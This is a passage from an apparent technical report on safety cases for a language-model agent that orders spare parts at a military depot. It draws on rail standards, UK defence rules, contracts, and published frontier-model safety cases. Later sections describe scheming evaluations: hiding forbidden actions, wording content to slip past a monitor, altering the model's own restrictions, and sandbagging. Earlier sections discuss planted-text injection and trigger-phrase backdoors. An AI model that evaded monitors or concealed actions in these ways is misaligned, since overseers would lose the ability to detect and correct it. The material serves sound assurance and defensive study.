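This is a stronger argument than one based on the model's test scores, but it still needs support. Henon assumes that only clear track can look like two parallel lines at that spacing, but a branch hanging over the track might leave both rails visible. He presents the work as a proof of concept and says the approach suits problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, and the depot's guard has the same limit.

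The models in these projects are perception models, not language-model agents, and they stay fixed between releases. Each turns sensor data into a narrow kind of output, such as the position of a track, and its developers control the training data. The depot's agent reads open-ended text and takes actions that change what it reads next. Its integrator has never seen the training data, so it could not check the labels. Two of the project's simplifying assumptions would also fail at the depot. Parts and vehicles change during the agent's life, and a military depot has to expect adversaries, whereas Schnitzer and colleagues set aside deliberate attacks on the camera images as very unlikely.

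### Five conditions for the spare-parts agent

The way rail handles conditions could still work for a language model. A provider could issue conditions like these with its model, and the integrator would have to account for each:

| Provider's condition | Hazard if nobody meets it | How the integrator meets it | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use only the model version that this safety case names | An untested version picks the wrong part | The connecting software stops the agent if a reply carries another version name; testers confirm this with a false name | The supervisor must call in clerks when the agent stops |
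| 2. Before any action that could lead to injury, check the output by a method that does not use this model | The wrong brake part leaves the depot | The guard checks every order, using the independent stock count; a trial measures how many wrong orders it misses | A clerk must approve orders for safety-critical parts |
| 3. Assume that any text the model reads could change its task | Planted text causes a harmful order | The agent's login can only reserve parts and book carriers; testers plant instructions in requests, catalogue entries and carrier messages | The administrator must not widen the permissions |
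| 4. Use the model only for requests in English | The model misreads which vehicle needs the part | The connecting software sends other requests to a clerk; testers submit requests in several languages | Clerks must handle those requests |
| 5. Keep another way to do urgent work, because the model may refuse or stop answering | An ambulance stays off the road for lack of a part | The connecting software sends unanswered requests to a clerk; the integrator rehearses an outage | The depot commander must keep enough trained clerks |

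Condition 1 binds only the user, so it is of little use unless the provider also promises not to change the model behind the same version name. It can also conflict with security. EN 50129 notes that security fixes need to be quick, whereas safety-related software needs thorough testing before any update. If a new version of the model resisted planted instructions better, the depot would have to choose between the version it had tested and the one that was harder to attack. The depot could restrict the agent to low-risk parts while it tested the new version.

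The integrator can only partly meet condition 2, because the guard misses some wrong orders and leaves them to the clerk, and nobody has measured how well the clerk catches errors. The case should record this condition as partly open. Marking it as met because a guard exists would be the kind of mistake EN 50129 warns about.

The wording of condition 2 also affects who does the work. A cautious provider might instead write "The customer must verify every output". Clerks would then have to work out the right part for all 200 requests a day, and the agent would save them little time. The integrator should challenge a condition like that before building on the model, because once the agent is in service the depot may have no practical alternative.

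Condition 5 depends on the commander, so the case needs the commander's written acceptance and a regular check that the clerks are still there.

### Where the comparison with rail fails

Most model providers don't issue application conditions of this kind, and no independent assessor has approved the depot's model as a part for others to build on. Some AI developers write safety cases for their models, but these mainly address catastrophic risks.

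In rail, an integrator that meets a supplier's conditions gets a checked limit on how often the part will fail dangerously. The supplier has argued, and an assessor has checked, that the signal controller will fail dangerously no more than once in 2 million hours if somebody tests it every day. The depot's integrator could write and meet all five conditions itself, which would reduce known hazards, but nobody would have promised how often the model picks the right part.

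A rail supplier's approved part also has a defined job. Nobody has defined all the jobs of a general-purpose model, so even a willing provider could not list every condition for using it safely. A provider could more realistically write a case for a narrower use, such as choosing items from a catalogue, and list the conditions for that use.

For now, the depot's model is more like rail's pre-existing equipment than an approved product. The integrator can still send the provider the five conditions and ask for written answers. Even a promise to keep the named version unchanged for six months would turn one assumption in the dependency register into a commitment the depot could enforce.

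## Meeting defence requirements when supplier evidence is missing

The model's provider may ignore the depot's five conditions or answer only some of them. Either would leave what engineers call an assurance deficit, a gap between the evidence an argument needs and the evidence available. Under British defence rules, a supplier's silence is not an excuse, so the integrator has to find other evidence, claim less or keep the agent out of service.

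### What JSP 936 requires of bought-in AI

Paragraph 198 of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, requires the same level of confidence in AI from outside the Ministry as in AI developed within or for it. It says this can be harder than with ordinary software, and that teams may have to arrange extra assurance work to make up for missing evidence. The depot's agent would come under the directive, which lists logistics planning as an example of AI in scope. Common office tools are out of scope if their output poses little risk.

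The AI's buyers must require the supplier to show that it can deliver a product to the level of confidence required for its use. For a safety-related use, the supplier must show that it has suitable staff, processes and experience, and provide evidence for the safety argument. A supplier that builds on another party's software must also give "compelling arguments" that doing so has not undermined confidence in the product. If the depot's integrator is a contractor, it has this duty, although the model's provider holds most of the information the integrator would need.

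Other paragraphs set more specific requirements, and the depot could meet them only in part:

| Requirement in JSP 936 | What the depot can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The origin of all data used to train and test the AI (paragraph 202) | Records of its own test requests | Almost everything about the model's training data |
| The model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses (165) | The provider's published documents; errors seen in trials | Weaknesses the provider knows about but has not published |
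| Tests across the operating limits, including realistic edge cases (170) | Trials with the depot's own catalogue | Cases that nobody thought to include |
| Tests of old and new behaviour after an update (172) | Results on a stored set of past requests | Reliable notice that an update has happened |

Taken literally, the requirement on training data would rule out any model whose provider keeps that data secret. But JSP 936 allows "tailoring", under which a team that cannot comply with a requirement must assess and manage the additional risk. Paragraph 64 similarly recommends finding another way to understand a system well enough when security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full visibility.

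Suppose the depot tailors the requirement on training data. The Ministry asks about the data partly because an adversary may have planted something in it. The model might then behave normally except when a request contains a particular phrase, and the depot's tests would almost certainly not include that phrase. The guard would still block any order that broke its rules, but a wrong order that broke no rule could get through. The case should record that risk. The risk owner should also see every tailored requirement in a single list, because a series of individually reasonable changes could otherwise remove most of the standard.

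In its cover note, the Ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. This version of JSP 936 dates from November 2024, and the Ministry committed to reviewing it at least every two years. An integrator should therefore check for a newer version and state in the case which one it used.

### Who signs, and where the Defence Standards fit

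The level of ethical risk determines how senior the approver must be. The Ministry of Defence makes the risk owner separately responsible for judging, throughout the system's life, whether the evidence is adequate. Before a project reuses an existing model, the risk owner must also be satisfied that they have enough information about it to understand the risk. At the depot, the risk owner would have to decide whether the provider's documents and the integrator's trials together give enough information about the hosted model. A risk owner who isn't satisfied has grounds to stop the project before anyone tests an order.

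The Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that AI developed outside the UK meets the Ministry's ethics policy. When a system moves from development into use, the officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk of using it, so a development team can't hand over an agent with risks that nobody at the depot has accepted. The executive board of each major part of the Ministry also reports on AI ethics every year to the second permanent secretary, and must have auditable evidence for its report.

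Defence Standard 00-056 covers managing the safety of a whole system, and 00-055 covers the software within it ("programmable elements"). JSP 936 requires projects to show compliance with both where appropriate. For the depot, 00-056 would apply to the whole route from a mechanic's request to a possible injury, including the clerk and the storeroom. 00-055 would apply to the guard, the connecting software and the model. According to the Ministry, 00-055 addresses machine learning but no other kind of AI, which is enough here because a language model is a form of machine learning.

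Standard 00-056 defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm. The depot therefore can't show that its agent is safe until somebody has decided what level of harm is acceptable. The threshold for wrong dispatches is part of that decision.

### What the military aviation regulator advises

The Military Aviation Authority's notice of October 2025 covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It isn't aimed at logistics systems, though the Authority suggests that the notice's principles may be useful there. It is worth reading at a depot because it gives more definite advice than JSP 936 on designing around an AI component.

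For early uses of machine learning, the Authority recommends training a model on large, high-quality datasets and then keeping it fixed while it is in use. A system that adjusts its own behaviour in service would bring "significant certification challenges". The depot's hosted model may never learn from the depot's requests, but the provider can replace it, which would affect the evidence in much the same way as learning in use. To have a fixed model, the depot would need either an enforceable promise from the provider not to change it or a copy of a model to run on its own servers. Its own copy would stay the same until the depot changed it, and nobody could withdraw it overnight. But the depot would have to maintain and protect the servers, and would still have little evidence about how the developer trained the model.

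The Authority also recommends safety monitors "developed using traditional techniques" to keep the whole system's behaviour within bounds. The depot's guard is one such monitor. The Authority expects an assurance deficit for uncrewed aircraft whose AI adapts in service. It suggests manual overrides, "kill" switches and safety-net designs as possible remedies. The depot's equivalents are the supervisor's stop command and the power to hold consignments at the gate.

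When an applicant can't comply with any standard, either because no suitable one exists or because the AI is too unpredictable, the Authority still expects a safety case. The applicant has to gather evidence through trials, testing and analysis, then keep looking for counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system is not safe, while it is in service. The Authority warns that nobody can test an AI component in all foreseeable conditions, and that testing is no substitute for proper control of its development.

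The depot's integrator has no such control, and more testing would not fully make up for this. The notice's remaining option is to acknowledge that the model may behave abnormally and limit the consequences, as the guard and the independent stock count do.

For certified aircraft, the applicant raises a formal review item so that the Authority can agree to the assurance approach, and the Authority wants to hear from applicants as early as possible. The depot could likewise take its list of missing evidence to its assessor before it signs a contract with a provider, while it can still choose a different model.

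### The Turing Institute's system card

Powell and Oswald (2024) propose a scheme for this problem in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*. They are researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and they interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities. In their scheme, the supplier and the customer together fill in a standard form, called a system card, using guidance on what counts as good evidence. Trained reviewers then assess the card, and contract clauses oblige the supplier to share what the reviewers need.

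The card has six parts, which the depot might fill in like this:

| Part of the card | What it records | Possible entry at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Version, purpose, responsible people and main concerns | Configuration 1, with an amber warning on the supply chain |
| Mission and legal basis | Users, prohibited uses and alternatives without AI | The human desk as the alternative |
| Supply chain | Who did each stage, and where data, hardware and models came from | A named contact at the provider; training data "not disclosed" |
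| Performance and security | Results, the reasons for choosing each measure, and attack tests | Errors by type of part; trials with planted text |
| Ethics | Fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, privacy | Whether messages to the carrier reveal personal details |
| Later review | Staff training, monitoring, and dates for updates and reviews | Review after six months or any change |

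A fixed form makes gaps in the evidence visible, because an entry that reads "not disclosed" is hard to overlook. Powell and Oswald found that readers of a long free-form document, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-4, can easily be convinced by the evidence it contains and struggle to see what is missing. The shorter "model cards" that developers commonly publish tend not to separate claims from evidence. One interviewee complained that people can "just write down an opinion".

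Powell and Oswald call the completed card an assurance case, but it lacks the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. A reviewer could find the error rate for brake parts on the card and still not know why that rate is low enough. The depot could use the card as an index to the evidence and keep the argument in a separate document.

Powell and Oswald also want one group of people to fill in the card and another to assess it. Their interviewees suggested site visits, access to security-cleared staff at the supplier and independent results from operational tests. Many doubted that government has enough skilled people to do the reviewing, and one called ignorance in the defence and security sector the biggest obstacle to buying effective systems. If the supplier won't complete the supply-chain part, the customer fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Powell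 and Oswald leave open whether an undisclosed source of training data should be a warning sign. They illustrate the scheme only with hypothetical cases and recommend trying it on real ones.

A supplier may have a legitimate reason to withhold evidence, because it may contain trade secrets. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on discussions with people in industry, calls the conflict between intellectual property and safety fundamental. It mentions a possible modular case, in which a supplier hides the inner part of its module. The depot's integrator would see what the provider claims and under which conditions, but not the supporting evidence. Somebody other than the provider, such as an assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement, would still have to read the hidden part, because otherwise the integrator would have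 little more than the provider's word that the evidence supports the claims.

### What a contract can secure

A lawyer told Powell and Oswald that "contract is king", and they recommend clauses that give the customer a right to audits and spot checks, including by an independent third party. The supplier could share its confidential material in a controlled setting or through escrow, where a neutral party holds it. Other clauses would require the supplier to document where its data came from, report and repair faults, and preserve a snapshot of the system at the time of any harm. The City of Amsterdam and the European Commission have published standard clauses that a buyer could adapt, though for a British government contract they would have to fit the law of England and Wales.

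The Ministry of Defence also wants contracts to settle who owns the data, algorithms, models and tests. The tests are easy to overlook, but if the provider obtained the depot's test requests and trained a later model on them, that model could do well on the test without being any better at choosing parts. The integrator should therefore own its test requests and forbid the provider to train on them.

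A contract clause obliges the provider to act but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the provider promises to keep a version unchanged for six months and then changes it, the depot may be entitled to compensation, but the wrong brake part will already have left. The depot therefore needs its own check for each important promise, such as repeating a fixed set of old requests every morning and comparing the answers.

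Thirty days' notice of a new version would cover only 6,000 live requests, too few to show whether that version met the threshold. The depot should work out how long it needs to test a new version, using stored requests to speed up the testing, and then negotiate a notice period at least that long.

Whether a provider agrees to any of this depends on how much it wants the business. Powell and Oswald note that suppliers often have significant bargaining power. One depot with 200 requests a day is a small customer, so it would probably get better terms under a contract that the Ministry negotiated for many users.

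Supply can also end for reasons unrelated to the model's performance. The Ministry asks teams to check whether foreign export controls on data, algorithms or models could restrict its freedom to operate and upgrade a system. Powell and Oswald raise the possibility that a change in the provider's ownership could create a security risk. The provider's terms of use can also end supply. If they forbid work connected with weapons and the depot adds smoke-grenade launchers to the agent's list of parts, the provider might consider this a breach and close the account, or the Ministry might refuse to let a company decide what its depots may order. Either decision would stop the agent.

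The depot can reduce this risk by having the provider agree in writing to the whole list of parts, and to continue service for a set period if the two sides have a dispute. It can also test a second provider's model in advance. Changing models would invalidate the measured error rate, but most of the evidence about permissions, the guard's rules and the independent stock count would still apply. A case that depends less on the model is therefore easier to move to another supplier.

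### How American guidance compares

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, set out a process for the US Department of Defense, where several of them worked. Its main claim is always that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The process has three phases:

1. Prepare: the developers describe the mission and the system, split the main claim into smaller ones, and agree on what evidence each needs and who will review it.
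2. Establish: they test the system, fix what they find and test again, until the people with a stake in the system accept the case.
3. Maintain: they monitor the system in service, control changes to it, and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes or unexpected risks.

The framework aims partly to stop specialists from working in isolation. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither notices that a misleading image could make the robot move dangerously. At the depot, one team might test whether outsiders can steal the agent's login while another uses honest requests to test the agent's choice of parts. Both teams could then miss planted text that makes the agent choose the wrong brake part.

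The American framework sets no acceptable level of risk, prescribes no test methods, assigns no roles and has no specific rule for evidence that a supplier withholds. Britain's JSP 936 doesn't set a level of risk either, but it specifies who may approve a system and states that buying a model does not lower the confidence required. A depot could use the framework's phases as a work plan and JSP 936 to decide who has to be satisfied.

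Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether American guidance tells a project team what to do in enough detail. They invented a programme in which AI recommends targets from images, radar and signals intelligence, and traced it through the planning stage of the department's main process for buying software. As a comparison, they did the same for a conventional program that plans flights. They rated the guidance for the AI programme in five areas as explicit, partial or absent:

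| Area | Rating | What a team might lack |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Little, provided that it finds the supplementary guidance on AI |
| Data and rights to use it | Partial | Minimum standards for the origin and labelling of data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Management after delivery | Partial | Clear triggers for retraining |
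| Human oversight | Partial | Standard points at which somebody must review it |

The traceability result is the most relevant to missing supplier evidence. Ordinary version control was generally enough for the flight planner. But if the targeting system failed, the team might be unable to tell whether the cause was an attack on the software, poisoned training data, a compromised model or an untrustworthy component from another company. For the same reason, the depot's logs should record the instructions, catalogue and stock data behind each order, as well as the model version.

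These ratings are one analyst's judgements about an invented programme and cover only planning documents. Lugo and Davis add that their findings may apply less to simpler AI services for office use. The depot's agent is bought much like such a service, but its mistakes can injure people, so the gaps Lugo and Davis found are at least worth checking for.

### How the British rules work in practice

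There is little evidence of how well teams apply JSP 936. Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) reviews the directive's requirements and identifies eight areas of difficulty. These include managing evidence, how people and AI work together, and ethics, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive is a sound foundation for governance but that safe use will need better methods, guidance and organisational skills. Their review interprets the directive's text, so it can show where teams are likely to struggle but not how often projects have failed to comply.

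The shortage of skills also appears in the directive. When the Ministry of Defence published it, none of its AI-specific roles had a set description of the competence required. Teams without enough expertise must bring in outside support. For a depot, this could mean hiring people to judge evidence that the provider hasn't supplied.

*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), a news article from November, reports from a freedom-of-information request that the Ministry leaves individual staff to verify information that AI generates. This concerns office work, not agents that order brake parts, and JSP 936 itself makes users responsible for checking the output of low-risk office tools. Because the approval of the depot's clerks is part of the safety argument, the same arrangement would be much too weak for them unless the depot also measured how many errors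 they catch.

### What can stand in for the missing evidence

The depot has five ways to deal with an assurance deficit. This table lists them in order of how much of the original main claim each can support:

| Substitute | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Own testing | How often Configuration 1 errs on the depot's own requests | Rare triggers; every other version of the model |
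| Access under contract | That the version is fixed, and which faults the provider knows about | Whether the model chooses the right parts |
| Independent evaluators | General properties, such as resistance to planted text | Performance with the depot's catalogue and tools |
| Restricted use | A narrower claim that depends less on the model | The excluded work, which clerks must do |
| Refusal to deploy | No claim about the agent | The delays and errors of the human desk |

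The order would change for other claims. Testing is the best evidence of how often the agent errs, but only a contract can support the claim that the provider will still offer the same version in March. Restricting the agent's use narrows the claim until the available evidence is enough, and refusing to deploy the agent removes the need for the claim, but neither adds evidence.

An integrator that does its own testing needs only access to the model from the provider, and it can test with the real catalogue, mechanics' actual wording and the tools the agent will have in service. JSP 936 makes such tests central because it accepts that an individual decision by a machine-learning system may be impossible to explain. The tests take time and staff, and the integrator may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good, so it should fix the number of test requests and the pass mark in advance.

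An independent evaluator may get access that a provider would never give a depot. *Launching the AI Model Arena*, published by the Ministry's Defence AI Centre in November 2025, announced a pilot platform that could help. Suppliers can use it to have up to 100 models assessed at the same time for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The Centre aimed to have it running by March 2026. Side-by-side results on a logistics task would be a good reason to prefer one model to another, but they would not show that the depot's agent meets its threshold, because the agent also includes a guard, two tools and a stock feed that the Arena would not have tested.

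The Defence AI Centre's announcement describes the Arena's results as a way to sort candidates ahead of more comprehensive testing before deployment. An integrator should use them only for that, although the Centre expects the platform eventually to give "the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. The integrator should also check that the version in the Arena is the one it intends to use.

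Restricting the agent's use can change the argument considerably. Suppose 60 of the 200 daily requests are for safety-critical parts or dangerous goods, and the depot leaves those to the clerks. The agent handles the other 140, and the guard blocks any order for an item on the excluded list. The argument then depends on whether a short program checks a list correctly, instead of how well a language model understands brakes. The list must also be correct, since a brake part recorded as an ordinary item would get through. The restriction does not reduce the clerks' own mistakes, so the unit would gain speed on routine parts but no extra safety.

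Refusing to deploy the agent is right when the claim depends on the missing evidence and nothing else can replace it. The depot could accept secret training data, because the guard limits some of the harm and trials measure how often the agent errs. But it would need the provider to identify the model version behind each reply, because the main claim is about a named version. The risk owner should write down such grounds for refusal before the depot signs a contract, because refusing will be much harder once the clerks have moved to other jobs.

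## Using a model developer's safety case as evidence

Some developers of large models publish their own safety arguments. If one has already done so for the depot's model, the integrator might hope to build on that argument. It would help most with the risk that the model behaves well in trials and then deliberately does harm in service, which the depot can hardly test for.

### Three kinds of argument

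Safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, became a research subject in 2024. Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework that year, and so did Buhl and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues observe that both groups justified borrowing the method by citing its use in safety-critical industries. Britain's AI Security Institute then started a research programme on safety cases, and its researchers have drafted templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

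Safety cases for frontier models mostly use one of three arguments. One is the inability argument, which holds that the model lacks an ability needed to cause the harm. For example, if a model can't write working attack code, nobody has to trust it not to write any. The argument is simple, but it fails as soon as a new model gains the ability.

In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model could do the harm but claims that safeguards would prevent it. For example, the developer might filter the model's answers, close the accounts of people who keep asking for help with weapons, and train the model to refuse such requests. In some of these arguments, the developer treats the model itself as untrusted and relies on people and software to supervise it.

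The third argument is that the model could do the harm but can be trusted not to, because its training gave it suitable goals. This is the hardest to support, since a model with bad goals might behave just as well while people were watching.

An integrator also has to ask which parts of an argument still hold at the customer's site. A filter on the provider's servers protects every customer, including the depot, but a team that reviews the model's work inside the developer's offices doesn't protect the depot.

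### DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme

Google DeepMind published a detailed inability case in 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al.). It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The main claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had such goals.

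The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth here means evading oversight as well as the most skilled humans could. Situational awareness means knowing basic facts about its own deployment and oversight, and being able to use them.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both steps are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind doesn't have to show what goals the model has, which would be much harder.

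DeepMind supported the first step partly by comparing the model with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. For the second step, it gave the model five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to take a forbidden action and hide the traces. In another, it had to word prohibited content so that a monitoring program would miss it. In most of the awareness tests, the model could complete a computer task only by noticing and changing a restriction in its own settings.

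Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of the awareness tests and did poorly on the two most demanding stealth tests. But when DeepMind compared the model with a small number of people, the results on two of the five stealth tests went against DeepMind's claim. In one test, models covertly influenced people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time.

DeepMind expected its conclusion to apply to the model's immediate successors for four months. It also listed several defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim, inference or piece of evidence might be wrong. For example, the model might act faster than people can review its work, or deliberately do badly on the tests (sandbagging).

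### What outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They praised DeepMind's paper for being unusually open about its structure and weaknesses. They held it to the standard of a case that supports a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. Some of their criticisms would matter less if the paper was only research.

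Several terms were too vague to review. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose a threshold of about $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could have meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

The reviewers challenged the first step with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody with access to an important system made a change that ordinary checks didn't catch.

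These examples are less decisive than they look, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm and nobody in either case was trying to deceive anyone. But the CrowdStrike accident does show that people under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm, contrary to the assumption behind DeepMind's comparison with employees.

The tests in the second step supported a narrower claim than the one DeepMind needed. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately confirmed that the model lacked the abilities on these tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it would lack them in real use. Nine of the 11 awareness tests involved finding and changing a setting, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. The tests also recorded only what the model did, so they couldn't show whether it had failed to notice a restriction or had noticed it and chosen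 not to act. Most of the tests took place in a single session, so they would miss knowledge that an agent with memory accumulates over weeks.

In principle, the argument has some protection against error, because it still holds if the model lacks only one of the two abilities. But DeepMind tested both abilities in the same way, so a model that was sandbagging could have hidden both. Sandbagging would then be a shared cause of error, like the stock feed that misleads both the depot's agent and its guard.

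### A robot maker tries to reuse the case

A second project, reported in Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), then tested whether DeepMind's argument could serve as a component safety case. This is a supplier's safety argument for one part, written so that the integrator can build on it. The trial's main purpose, however, was to test a method for showing that decision-makers understand a safety case. A team of four spent 12 weeks playing the staff of RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work beside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

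The team found three obstacles. DeepMind's argument covered use inside Google, where DeepMind could make assumptions about oversight, but RobotCorp would get the model without that oversight. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's inability argument was arguably a safeguards argument, because it depended on people and systems that RobotCorp wouldn't receive.

The second obstacle was that DeepMind's claim covered only severe harm, whereas RobotCorp considered any death or any loss above $10 million unacceptable. A robot could therefore kill a worker without contradicting DeepMind's claim. The third obstacle was that many of the defeaters DeepMind and the reviewers had found were still unresolved.

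The team did keep the cautious assumption that the model might be misaligned, and it used the known defeaters to identify where RobotCorp needed its own protections. The team also kept DeepMind's argument as one of three lines of support in its draft, though it expected to remove that argument later. Of the 18 defeaters the team listed for its own case, 11 concerned DeepMind's argument.

RobotCorp's new case depended more on the rest of the system. The team restricted the agent to writing product code and planned checks on that code. It also proposed physical limits on the robots that no software could override. The main claim became that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team divided this allowance among three causes:

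| Cause of harm | Share of the allowance | How far the team got |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Developed in most detail, with evidence still to gather |

The shares add up to 1 in 10,000, a target the team acknowledged it had not derived from anything. Its draft didn't justify deploying the agent. The team instead changed the question to whether RobotCorp should pay for more work on the protections and the evidence.

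This was a single exercise with no real evidence about the new protections, and two of its leading authors had also worked on the critical review. A different team might have found more to reuse. But the first two obstacles don't depend on anyone's opinion of the tests, and would remain even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed every one. The depot would face them too, since a wrong brake part that injured one driver would fall far below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The depot would also most need the branch on mistakes, which is one the RobotCorp team left to others.

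### What a component safety case would contain

Barrett and colleagues want developers to accept that their models become parts of other people's systems, and to supply the documents that suppliers in other safety-critical markets provide. Their proposal has three elements, which might look like this for the depot's model:

| Element | Purpose | Possible entry for the depot's model |
|---|---|---|
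| Application conditions, as in rail | To state what the safety claim assumes and what the integrator must do | "Check orders for safety-critical parts by a method that does not use this model" |
| Analysis of failures and vulnerabilities | To describe how the model fails or can be attacked, and how often | It sometimes confuses part numbers that differ by one character |
| Results of capability tests on a named configuration | To show how capable an adversary the integrator's protections must withstand | How often the model could disguise a harmful order as a routine one |

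Suppose the provider reported 10 wrong choices in 10,000 catalogue searches, eight of them between part numbers that differed by one character. The depot couldn't adopt that error rate, because its own catalogue might contain many more such pairs. But it could have the connecting software prompt mechanics to confirm those part numbers, and it could include many such pairs in its own tests.

An inability argument that assumed nothing about oversight would be especially useful because it would apply wherever the model was deployed. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can keep making such arguments for their most capable models, citing the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An argument that the model can be trusted anywhere would also cover every deployment, but they know of no safety case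 that makes one. Customers therefore have to design their own protections and show that these work, which Barrett and colleagues call "a major structural problem" for a technology with millions of deployers.

Attackers would also read a published list of weaknesses. The earlier review recommends saying publicly that such sensitive evidence exists and what role it plays in the argument, but showing the evidence itself only to trusted reviewers.

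### Whether frontier cases should follow older practice

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. These researchers justify safety cases by their use in other industries, and Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails unless the researchers also adopt those industries' techniques.

The biggest gap in frontier safety cases is that they don't cover the whole life of the system. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, change the design in response to the hazards they identify, and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. Frontier cases mostly begin after training and argue that the developer's tests found nothing too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where a system is safe because of decisions engineers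 made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

They also found that a template on cyberattacks attached evidence directly to a claim, with no argument connecting them. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found the same fault in it.

Habli and colleagues at the University of York offer a broader model in their BIG argument. The initials stand for balanced, integrated and grounded:

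- A balanced case considers safety alongside issues such as privacy and fairness.
- An integrated case combines technical, social and ethical reasoning in one traceable argument.
- A grounded case follows established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk.

The argument about a frontier model's dangerous abilities then becomes one part of a case about a whole system in a particular use. This suits the depot, where whether a wrong dispatch happens depends on the guard, the stock data and the clerk as well as the model.

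Researchers who write frontier cases work differently because developers discover a model's abilities only after training it and can't list the hazards of every customer's use. A developer knows nothing about a depot's brake parts, for example. It can more easily ask whether the model could cause a catastrophe anywhere. Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on deployment decisions, though they noted that others could adapt their framework to decisions about training.

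These reasons explain why frontier cases depend so heavily on tests, but they don't justify leaving out how the developer chose its training data or what it changed after finding a problem. An integrator can run its own tests but can get that history only from the developer, which makes the York criticism more important to integrators.

Feakins and colleagues object to a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because the stages of development affect one another. But they also recognise that a large safety case can include analyses of components. Their view is compatible with support for component safety cases as long as somebody brings the analyses together, which is the integrator's job at the depot.

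Lee and colleagues take a more practical approach, sorting the contents of AI safety cases into three types of claim, five of argument and seven of evidence. They accept that real cases will mix these types. The evidence types include tests, expert judgement, records from service and studies of the model's internal workings. Sorting DeepMind's evidence this way would quickly show its main weakness, which is that nearly all of it comes from tests of behaviour.

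They also provide templates and four reusable patterns. One covers comparisons with an existing process when there is no definitive set of right answers, and another covers updates to a model. They illustrate the approach with an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. The depot could use the comparison pattern for its argument about the human desk. But a completed template doesn't show that the evidence is strong, and an integrator in a hurry could easily treat the templates as forms to fill in.

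### What developers publish now

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing its abilities, known risks and test results. The cards often include work by outsiders. Apollo Research, which studies scheming, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026. OpenAI says outside tests of its earlier GPT-5 also covered hacking and planning laboratory work. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the scheming case.

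Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which give longer arguments about catastrophic risk. The evaluator METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but argued that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An integrator who quoted only the overall conclusion would miss that disagreement.

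The depot's case should also give the date of any report it cites, because the developer may later revise it. After METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, it published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. The report came from a pilot exercise in which each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

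### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

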